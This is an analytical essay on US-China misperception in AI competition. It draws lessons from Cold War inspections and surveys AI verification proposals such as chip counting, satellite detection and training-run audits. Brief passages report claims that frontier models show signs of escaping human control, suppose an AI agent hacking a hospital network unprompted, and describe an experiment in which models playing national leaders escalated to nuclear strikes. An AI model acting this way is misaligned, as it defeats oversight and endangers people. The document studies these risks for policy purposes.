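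Most of the evidence on the other side comes from Chinese company leaders. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point toward superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but do not yet expect superintelligence, though Wu's speech does not fit this well.

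These statements show that some Chinese companies have aims like those of American ones, but not that the Chinese government has ordered a race. American critics of China sometimes treat a company's ambitions as state policy, much as a Chinese reader might treat OpenAI's ambitions as Washington's. The inference is stronger for China, because the party has more power over companies there, but it still requires evidence that the state is directing money and chips to that goal.

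Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard whatever China is currently planning. He wrote that a large lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on making superintelligence safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. His argument depends only on the possibility that China will try to catch up.

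Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would watch an American superintelligence being built without attacking first. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that. They argue that a race would push both countries to take less care, so the winner might lose control of what it had built. They also fear that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States is, so an American belief that was false when officials first stated it could become true.

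### What the *Qiushi* essay shows

Qing Yuan's essay of 16 November 2026 says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

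A government that believed this would have a reason not to race. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may see the passage as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing does not call for slower development. A government that meant to race could also easily publish such a warning in the hope that its rival would slow down.

The party press had discussed superintelligence before this warning. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a conversation on the subject with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version of Qing's essay that kept the passage on human survival and left out the one on export controls, so the editors evidently did not regard the warning as a mistake.

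Qing's essay as a whole does not support a simple account of China as either a hostile rival or a partner. It calls for keeping AI under human control, leaving industry room to experiment, and starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. An American could find support for the first account by quoting only the complaint about "certain countries", or for the second by quoting only the passage on survival.

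### Is "arms race" the right term?

Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals that increase their military spending or forces unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre found military spending on AI too small to qualify, and he pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He still saw a serious danger, because armed forces that believe they are in a race may cut testing short and deploy unsafe systems.

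The available figures are too poor to show whether military AI spending has jumped since Scharre wrote, although both armed forces clearly want more of the technology. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy used contracts awarded in 2020 to estimate in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones, for the 2026 fiscal year. The two numbers are not comparable because they cover different years and different things. China's official defense budget has grown by about 7 percent a year recently, but it does not show how much goes to AI.

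Scharre's test also measures military budgets, but companies pay for most frontier AI. American companies spend far more on data centers than either country's military is known to spend on AI. If the two countries do speed up in response to each other, much of the increase will appear in company accounts. It would still be wrong to call this an arms race, but the rivalry could be harmful even without a surge in military spending.

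### Did other countries misunderstand "Super Intelligence"?

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a kind of AI that does not yet exist, so foreign readers who took the term literally could have thought that Washington was announcing such a system or a crash program to build one.

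Chinese coverage mostly avoided that mistake. Chinese state television reported the next day that the order changed the wording of official documents but did not affect existing regulations and contracts. In *China Youth Daily*, Guan Jianbin, who heads an institute at a government research center, compared the order to Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. Guan thought Trump wanted to distract attention from AI's risks, help the industry and control the terms of debate. In ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao complains that a new name does nothing to fix AI's weak effect on productivity outside the technology sector.

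Mei Yang, writing for a Chinese policy review, saw more strategy in the order. Mei knew that superintelligence did not yet exist, but read the order as a signal that the United States was turning AI into a national strategic project. According to Mei, the new term separates today's industry, which is still called "AI" and receives support, from the future dangers of "Super Intelligence", which the government will regulate later. But the order requires agencies to use the new name for today's technology, so the text does not contain the distinction Mei described.

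The name of a new government body caused more confusion. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In English "force" can mean a task force or an army, and "intelligence" can mean thinking or spying, so translators had to choose between these meanings.

| Outlet | Its name for the body | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik's Chinese service (Russia) | 超级情报部队 | Super troops for secret intelligence |
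| Newtalk (Taiwan) | 超級智慧部隊 | Superintelligence troops |
| Ifeng (China) | 超级智能工作组 | Superintelligence working group |
| Xinhua, in English (China) | federal task force | A body that coordinates AI efforts |

Sputnik's version is a mistranslation, though the article beneath it correctly describes a group that will report on AI's risks and opportunities. Newtalk also explains that the body is an interagency group, and adds that Trump had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the American military. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) and Ifeng described it accurately from the start. Two weeks earlier, a Chinese military news page had run a headline saying that Trump's planned "AI troops" would speed up the transformation of the American armed forces, although the article itself said that the body would have little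 direct connection with the military.

A mistranslated phrase in an American report helped convince two Soviet mathematicians that the Space Shuttle was mainly a military craft. There is no sign that Chinese officials have based a decision on the words "super troops", and they could easily read the English original. They would still find some military involvement, since one of the body's vice chairs is the Pentagon's head of research. Ifeng also reported Clayton's view that it would be irresponsible for the United States to step back while China moved ahead, which is better evidence of American intentions than the name.

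Mei also compared the American force to the high-level groups that the Chinese leadership uses to direct several ministries toward one goal. This may be mirror-imaging, because the force's first task is to write a report within 120 days, and under its charter it must also guard against excessive regulation.

Even American officials have struggled with the new vocabulary. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". The White House had used "super intelligence" to promote a competition for children, so a foreign analyst who searched American documents for the term would learn very little about any attempt to build superintelligence.

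## What cleared up earlier misreadings?

Governments corrected several of their Cold War misreadings while the rivalry was still going on, with the help of satellites, scientific exchanges, visits and inspections. They could answer only some questions about a rival's program with each method, and some visitors went home more suspicious than when they arrived.

### What satellites could count

The Corona satellite photographs that ended fears of a missile gap could not show what happened inside buildings. Vaynman and Volpe quote Philip Farley, a State Department official, who wrote in 1967 that American intelligence could often locate nuclear plants, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection".

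A similar problem had defeated an American proposal to freeze missile numbers in 1964. Soviet missiles and spacecraft still shared rockets and launch pads, so Washington asked to inspect both military and civilian sites, and Moscow refused. After military and space rockets diverged in the early 1970s, American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets, while other scholars give more credit to better satellites.

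In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote intelligence, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. The agreements protected a kind of spying that Moscow had once denounced. But neither side had to change its ordinary building practices, so satellites still could not see a laser or a laboratory indoors.

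### Seismometers at Semipalatinsk

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused, citing doubts about verification. Seismometers can record an underground explosion from far away, but the strength of the signal also depends on the rock it passes through, so an outsider who does not know the rock can misjudge the size of the bomb.

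In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic monitoring stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had chaired the secret Soviet study of beam weapons, arranged the access. The NRDC physicist who led the American team called the project a demonstration that seismic monitoring could work inside a country (Cochran 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*).

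The team began installing the first station on 9 July. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the Soviet military had strongly opposed the project and obtained a condition that the Americans would turn off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed. The stations could therefore never record a Soviet nuclear test, so the scientists set off chemical explosives underground to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

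The experiment showed that foreigners could work beside a secret test site, and it gave them data for judging Soviet explosions from a distance. It did not change American policy. The NRDC and Moscow wanted to lower the existing limit of 150 kilotons and eventually ban all tests, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* (1989), the new knowledge was unlikely to persuade the Bush administration. The Central Committee had also told its propaganda department to exploit the project, which gave skeptics a reason to discount it.

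### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide interceptors across its whole territory. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. American officials said it broke the treaty and could be the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defense, tracking warheads and directing interceptors toward them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site*.

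Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, but Soviet officials knew this was untrue. In an internal note from December 1986, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Central Committee adviser Vitalii Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. He explained that the antenna faced inward across Soviet territory to cover the northeast, where missiles might come from.

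The CIA had reached much the same conclusion that June. Its analysts wrote that the radar would close a gap in Soviet early warning, and that its builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The report stayed secret until 2000, so it played no part in the public argument.

In September 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress, several experts and some journalists to the radar site. They spent almost four hours there, took more than 1,000 photographs, and met no interference. Cochran's team concluded from the spacing of the radar's sensors that it could serve only for early warning, not for directing interceptors. Cochran later called the radar a violation but not a threat.

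The visit therefore corrected only one of the two American suspicions. The House had already voted 416 to 0 in May, before the visit, that the radar violated the treaty. A State Department spokesman welcomed the openness but said that "these kinds of tours are no substitute for effective verification", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

Soviet leaders still tried to bargain with the radar. In October Gorbachev told the secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year, and Shultz replied that the United States would accept only demolition. In November six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum suggesting that Moscow link the radar to American ones in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow also considered violations of the ABM Treaty. The text is in the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating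 to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*.

Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) quotes a senior American official as saying that such frankness increased confidence in Moscow. Shevardnadze also said the leadership had needed some time to learn the whole truth, which Hoffman doubts because of the memorandum Shevardnadze had signed two years earlier. Even so, the admission was better evidence of a change in policy than the tour, because it embarrassed the Soviet government and came with a decision to demolish the radar.

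### The laser at Sary Shagan

*Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated annual Pentagon booklet that helped win support in Congress for military spending, claimed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites. An artist's drawing showed a domed building at Sary Shagan, the missile-defense test range on Lake Balkhash, firing a white beam into the sky. Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, repeated the allegation in November 1986.

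Velikhov proposed in February 1987 that Gorbachev invite Americans to see the lasers, and the Central Committee turned him down within days. The staff's reasons are in the National Security Archive's *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. Some of the equipment dated from the early 1970s, and a battery of ruby lasers looked "like a museum item". The staff expected visitors to conclude that Soviet engineers were either very backward or hiding something better. The staff also saw no reason to prove that the Soviet Union lacked a weapon that might help it against SDI.

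The staff also misread the Americans. They believed that American satellites could easily tell what the lasers were, so they took the Pentagon's claims for deliberate provocation and did not consider that American analysts might sincerely have overestimated the site.

Velikhov got his way two years later, on 8 July 1989, when ten Americans, including three members of Congress, two physicists and two journalists, toured the site. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989), an account of what they saw and what the resident scientists told them, lists 19 ruby lasers averaging five watts each and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser. Only one or two kilowatts of the carbon dioxide laser's output reached the mirror that aimed the beam. The mirrors had no cooling, and the control computer used 1960s technology and punched cards. Soviet scientists had tracked aircraft carrying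 reflectors at up to 70 kilometers but had never managed to track a satellite continuously.

By a rough calculation, the beam would have been far weaker than sunlight at a satellite 500 kilometers away. Even a perfect beam 30 centimeters wide, at the carbon dioxide laser's wavelength of 10.6 microns, would spread to about 43 meters across over that distance. Two kilowatts over that circle averages about 1.4 watts per square meter, compared with roughly 1,360 for sunlight, and the middle of the beam would be only a few times stronger than the average. A satellite's telescope pointed straight at the laser might be more vulnerable, because it would focus the light onto a detector. The visitors concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite.

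The Pentagon watched the visitors' videotape and stood by its claim. Its spokesman said there was "no change in our estimate of what the Soviets are up to", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The Pentagon was then requesting $94.5 million for anti-satellite research, citing the Soviet threat as a reason. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said the group had been duped and had seen only a "snapshot" of a much larger effort. The Central Committee's staff had predicted almost exactly this reply.

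Gaffney had a point about the rest of the Soviet program. The hosts refused to discuss laser research at other sites or let the visitors see it, and the 1987 staff note mentions plans for a newer anti-satellite project at the same range. The visitors also saw a large, empty underground room that the Soviet Union had built around 1970 for a high-power laser and then abandoned. The Pentagon was therefore right that Sary Shagan had begun as a weapons project, but it was wrong about what the equipment there could do. The visitors' numbers were much better evidence of that than the Pentagon's drawing.

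The tour led to more visits. In December Soviet officials went to California to see Alpha, the American chemical laser under development for SDI. The organizers wanted to show that the two countries could inspect each other's laboratories under a future treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Officials Arrive to Tour Laser Facility*. The Federation of American Scientists also organized a workshop where American and Soviet scientists discussed how to verify the brightness of lasers. Brightness is a laser's power divided by the angle over which its beam spreads, and it largely determines how much harm the laser can do at a distance. A limit on brightness could separate a tracking laser from a weapon without requiring proof of the owner's intent.

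### Visits that failed to reassure

American and British experts toured Soviet biological laboratories in January 1991, after a defector had described the secret weapons program at Biopreparat. According to Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, they left with deeper suspicions, which were correct. That December a Soviet team of 13 made a return visit to Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and a vaccine institute in Pennsylvania.

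Kanatjan Alibek gives the fullest account in *Biohazard*. He was a senior official at Biopreparat who had directed the concealment of the Soviet program since 1988, and he later moved to the United States. A colleague told him that before they left, Biopreparat's head, Yuri Kalinin, had given an order to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons".

Soviet military intelligence had briefed the team from satellite photographs and marked a round building at Fort Detrick as a possible test chamber. The building held gray powder that the Americans said was road salt, and a Soviet colonel confirmed this by tasting it. At Dugway, Alibek noticed that the laboratories resembled part of a Soviet weapons plant, but the doors were rusty and there were no animals or other signs of recent weapons work. At Pine Bluff he found dust on the floor and an abandoned notebook from 1973.

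Scale was the most useful clue. Alibek learned that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet program had two thousand. By the end of the Arkansas visit he was convinced that the Americans had stopped making biological weapons. The Defense Ministry officers disagreed, and one climbed a water tower to check what it was used for.

The team's ten-page report contained nothing that could prove an American program. Alibek says that Kalinin and another official, Grigory Shcherbakov, who had been on the trip, attached a summary claiming that it did, and that the military's biological weapons directorate recommended continuing offensive research. Kalinin had a strong interest in that conclusion whatever the visitors saw, because he needed an American threat to justify keeping Biopreparat.

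This account depends on Alibek's memoir alone, and he had quarreled bitterly with Kalinin. If it is accurate, the visitors gathered good evidence and their superiors discarded it. President Yeltsin nevertheless banned offensive biological research in April 1992, four months after the trip. American suspicion continued, and in August US officials were still waiting for an adequate account of Biopreparat, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow*.

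The biological visits were also harder than the radar and laser tours for a technical reason. A visitor can work out what a radar does from its antenna or estimate the harm a laser could do from its power, but vaccine laboratories and biological weapons laboratories use much of the same equipment. The Soviet team had also agreed to bring no testing instruments to America.

### Which technologies can states inspect?

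Vaynman and Volpe tried to explain such differences across all modern weapons. They listed 24 technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, and checked them against the text of every arms control agreement between 1816 and 2010. They left out supporting technologies such as communications and microprocessors. Most of these would have fitted their theory, but states had little reason to limit them anyway.

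They then rated each technology as high or low on distinguishability and on integration, meaning how broadly the technology is used in military and civilian life. Some ratings changed over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
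| **High integration** | 16 cases, including ships, aircraft and artillery. Mostly agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, spacecraft since 1970, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. One agreement, without verification |

A verified agreement is possible only if the least access that would reveal cheating is no more than the most access a government can allow without exposing other secrets. When military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors need more access because they have to look inside. When a technology is everywhere, a government can allow less access because an inspector checking one thing learns about many others. When a technology has both problems, inspectors are likely to need more access than a government can allow. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two problems a "dead zone".

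A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have required close inspection, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. But by the 1980s satellites also guided weapons, gathered intelligence and served civilian business. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal information that was too risky to disclose. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

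Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and extract plutonium if they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear plants are few and separate from most other industry, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear secrets but did not raise wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

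Governments could still deceive nuclear inspectors. Iraq did so in the 1980s, when International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors mainly checked the material and sites that a country declared. They were much better at confirming what a government showed them than at finding what it hid.

Vaynman and Volpe grade 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. A critic could object that they graded the evidence for their own theory. For example, they rate lasers as easy to distinguish, although the Pentagon and the visitors to Sary Shagan could not agree on what the lasers there were for. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, but the lack of a treaty on trucks may only mean that nobody wanted one. The claim about the dead zone therefore rests mainly on spacecraft, cyber weapons and drones.

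Governments can also use verification problems as an excuse to reject arms control. In 1984 the Reagan administration was testing its own anti-satellite missile and starting SDI, so it had reasons to oppose a ban on anti-satellite weapons even if inspectors could have enforced one. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters and claim only that technology has a separate effect. In their case studies, officials raised verification problems in private as well as in public, which makes it less likely that these were only a pretext.

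An agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether rivals understand each other. The Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons program while party to the Biological Weapons Convention. American analysts stopped believing in the missile gap without any treaty, and Soviet fear of SDI eased partly because, as Podvig argues, engineers had found ways to defeat a shield.

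## What would reduce misreading between AI powers?

In Vaynman and Volpe's study, arms control almost always failed when a technology's military and civilian versions looked alike and armies and businesses both used it widely. Both are true of AI. The United States and China have no agreement that lets either check what the other's AI developers are doing. They have begun with talks, which expose little, while researchers outside government work out how stricter arrangements might function.

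### Talks and an incident channel

Fudan University traces the official talks to Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. A year later the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This addressed the fear that a rival might let computers decide when to launch. But no outsider can tell whether an officer weighs a computer's advice or simply approves it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground.

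Little further cooperation followed before 2026, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese spokesman then confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

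| Date | In published texts | Only in speech |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue, a channel for AI incidents, and a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries | |
| November 2026 | Xi's remark that AI must always remain under human control | Plans to share methods for testing models before release, and a claim that the leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions |

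The September entries come from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House published similar wording on the dialogue and the channel. The November text is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions neither the incident channel nor military decisions.

The most striking promise therefore has the weakest record. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" also requires little, since an officer who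 approves a machine's list of fifty targets in one minute is involved.

A promise that only one side reports can itself cause a misreading. If a Chinese drone attacks without human approval, American officials may see a broken agreement that Chinese officials do not think they made. The two governments also both spoke of "strategic stability" after the May summit, but Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they did not mean the same thing.

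The incident channel could correct a narrower error, mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network without anyone telling it to. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and suspect a state attack. For the channel to help, the company has to notice what happened and tell Washington, Washington has to send a warning, and Chinese officials have to check it against the hospital's records. By sending the warning, Washington would admit that an American model had escaped control and reveal how long the company took to notice.

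A hostile government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. A warning would be more believable if it included technical details the victim could check. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Washington and Beijing may not agree on what counts as an AI incident. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the party's rule as well as to international security. A chatbot that spread banned political material might count as a serious incident in Beijing but not in Washington.

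Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow either country's AI work or change which one is ahead, and neither government could enforce or verify them. These limits probably made them easier to accept. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing should make such talks routine before an emergency. Bessent also wants the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump has been less enthusiastic, saying in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

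### Notices, shared tests and visits

China's government wrote in 2021 that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". For example, a state might mistake an exercise or a malfunctioning drone for the start of an attack.

In 2021, Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed an agreement on autonomous vehicles that would borrow from the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A navy might announce where its uncrewed vessels will operate, mark them clearly, and explain how they respond when another ship approaches. A rival would then be less likely to read a programmed turn as a threat, but it would also learn where the vessels are and how to provoke or trap them.

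Armed forces could also share test methods. A 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), shows what a shared test might look like. The researchers had language models act as the leaders of rival countries and choose among actions such as trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in the early rounds, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Two governments could run the same test on their own military models and exchange scores without handing over the models. But a poor score would expose a weakness, and neither government could confirm that the other had tested the model it actually uses.

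Inspections of AI sites would probably reveal less than Cold War inspections did. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different warhead. AI has no equivalent measurement. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do, has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

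Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still deciding how to use the technology. They see confidence-building measures as a tool for this stage, and they want AI researchers to develop better verification methods.

### Counting chips and checking training runs

Outsiders cannot count the copies of a model, but a few companies make nearly all the chips used to train models. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology, where each controlled product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

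Counting chips addresses errors about the size of a rival's program, such as the missile gap. A manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and buyer, and inspectors would later check that the chip was still where it should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centers by video, or asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. An owner who had secretly resold a chip could not send it back. The paper proposes these methods for enforcing American export controls, but treats that enforcement as a trial for later international agreements.

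*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight verification proposals, reports that Epoch AI, a private research group, had already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

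Satellites can find the largest data centers. One with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs bulky cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. In one researcher's test, a computer program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A one-gigawatt site draws a hundred times that much power, so satellites are good enough for today's largest training runs. Smaller sites will matter more as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips. A state might also manage to hide a site well above 10 megawatts, though Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide.

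Power records can show a large, constant load, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulation and other heavy computing can look like AI training. Nobody has published a false alarm rate for power-based detectors. Because cheating is probably rare, even a low rate could make most alarms false. Suppose a country has 1,000 large sites, five of which are secretly training a banned model. A detector that catches 90 percent of the cheating sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would raise about 54 alarms, about 50 of them false. A government that treated each alarm as proof would usually be wrong, and the monitoring system would itself cause misreadings.

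Inspectors could measure the network traffic in a data center, without reading it, to help tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. Chips training a single model exchange results constantly, while chips answering separate customers exchange much less across the building.

Belfield describes an auditing method that would protect commercial secrets. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

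In the other method, proposed by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in 2023, a developer saves copies of its model at regular intervals during training. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation and compares the results. If the developer has lied about one interval in ten, 30 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one lie. The inspector needs access to the model and its training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets, so researchers are looking for ways to run the check without exposing them.

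| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns how many chips | Private researchers have traced over three quarters, but no international registry exists |
| Satellite photographs | Data centers above about 10 megawatts | In use |
| Power records | Large, constant loads | Records exist, but outsiders need the electricity company's help and error rates are unknown |
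| Network measurements and chip challenges | Whether chips are busy, and perhaps with training | Proposals |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether a declared run was what its developer claimed | Proposals, with privacy unsolved |

The last two methods work only on chips that a state has declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that they could not stop a country from developing new AI methods in a secret data center and using them there. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other, or whether law and national pride would hinder such checks.

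Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they are for. It would also require each government to reveal where its data centers are, which would help a rival considering sabotage. Neither government is asking for such a count. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

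### Signals that cost something

Andrew Kydd's theory of costly signals explains why speeches do little to reassure rivals. Suppose gaining a rival's trust is worth 20 units to any government. A peaceful government would lose 10 units by keeping its best civilian models out of military hands, while a government planning an attack would lose 40. Only the peaceful government would benefit overall, so keeping the models out of military hands is evidence of peaceful intentions. Both governments could promise to keep AI under human control and lose almost nothing, so the promise doesn't help a rival tell them apart.

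A government could separate civilian and military AI work by assigning the military work to separate companies with their own staff, data centers and models. Rivals would then have less reason to mistake a civilian company for an arm of the military. Soviet specialists suspected the Space Shuttle partly because one craft served both NASA and the Air Force. Outsiders could check contracts, hiring and buildings, but they could not rule out that somebody had copied a civilian model onto a military server.

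A peaceful government may also lose more than 10 units by sending the signal, because if it feared attack, it would be giving up its best tools for defense. If the loss were 30, no government would send the signal, and the rival would learn nothing from its absence. Washington is moving in the opposite direction, with military contracts for the leading companies and orders to adopt AI faster. China has long encouraged civilian companies to work with its armed forces.

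Outside evaluators could correct a different error, which is overestimating what a company's unreleased models can do. Belfield expects independent evaluators, including government AI safety institutes, to test models before release and perhaps to have access to the weights. For a foreign government to believe them, they would have to be free to publish bad results and would probably need members from other countries. Letting them in would be a commercial risk for the company. But their tests would cover only that company's models, and its government could still be running a secret project elsewhere.

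Publishing safety findings is easier, and it helps developers everywhere avoid accidents. A country also gains if its rival's models are safer. But publishing them requires little sacrifice, so it reveals little about a country's intentions, and methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably are useful to armies too. Publishing a serious flaw that an intelligence agency could have exploited would be a stronger signal. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to that in December, when they announced the weaknesses in cryptography without revealing the methods.

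### Better estimates at home

A government can improve its own judgment without its rival's consent and without giving anything away. One method comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote about the psychology of analysis. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks the evidence against each one, and looks for evidence that contradicts an explanation rather than evidence that supports a favorite.

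Analysts could reduce misreading by listing several possible explanations for what a rival builds and giving weight only to evidence that fits some better than others. If a Chinese company built a huge data center that seemed unlikely to pay for itself, an American analyst might list three explanations: a secret military project, a race to superintelligence, and a company betting on future customers. The building's size and power supply fit all three, so they don't favor any of them. A published price list and thousands of paying customers would count against a secret military project. Soviet analysts of the Shuttle treated facts that fitted several explanations as support for their own.

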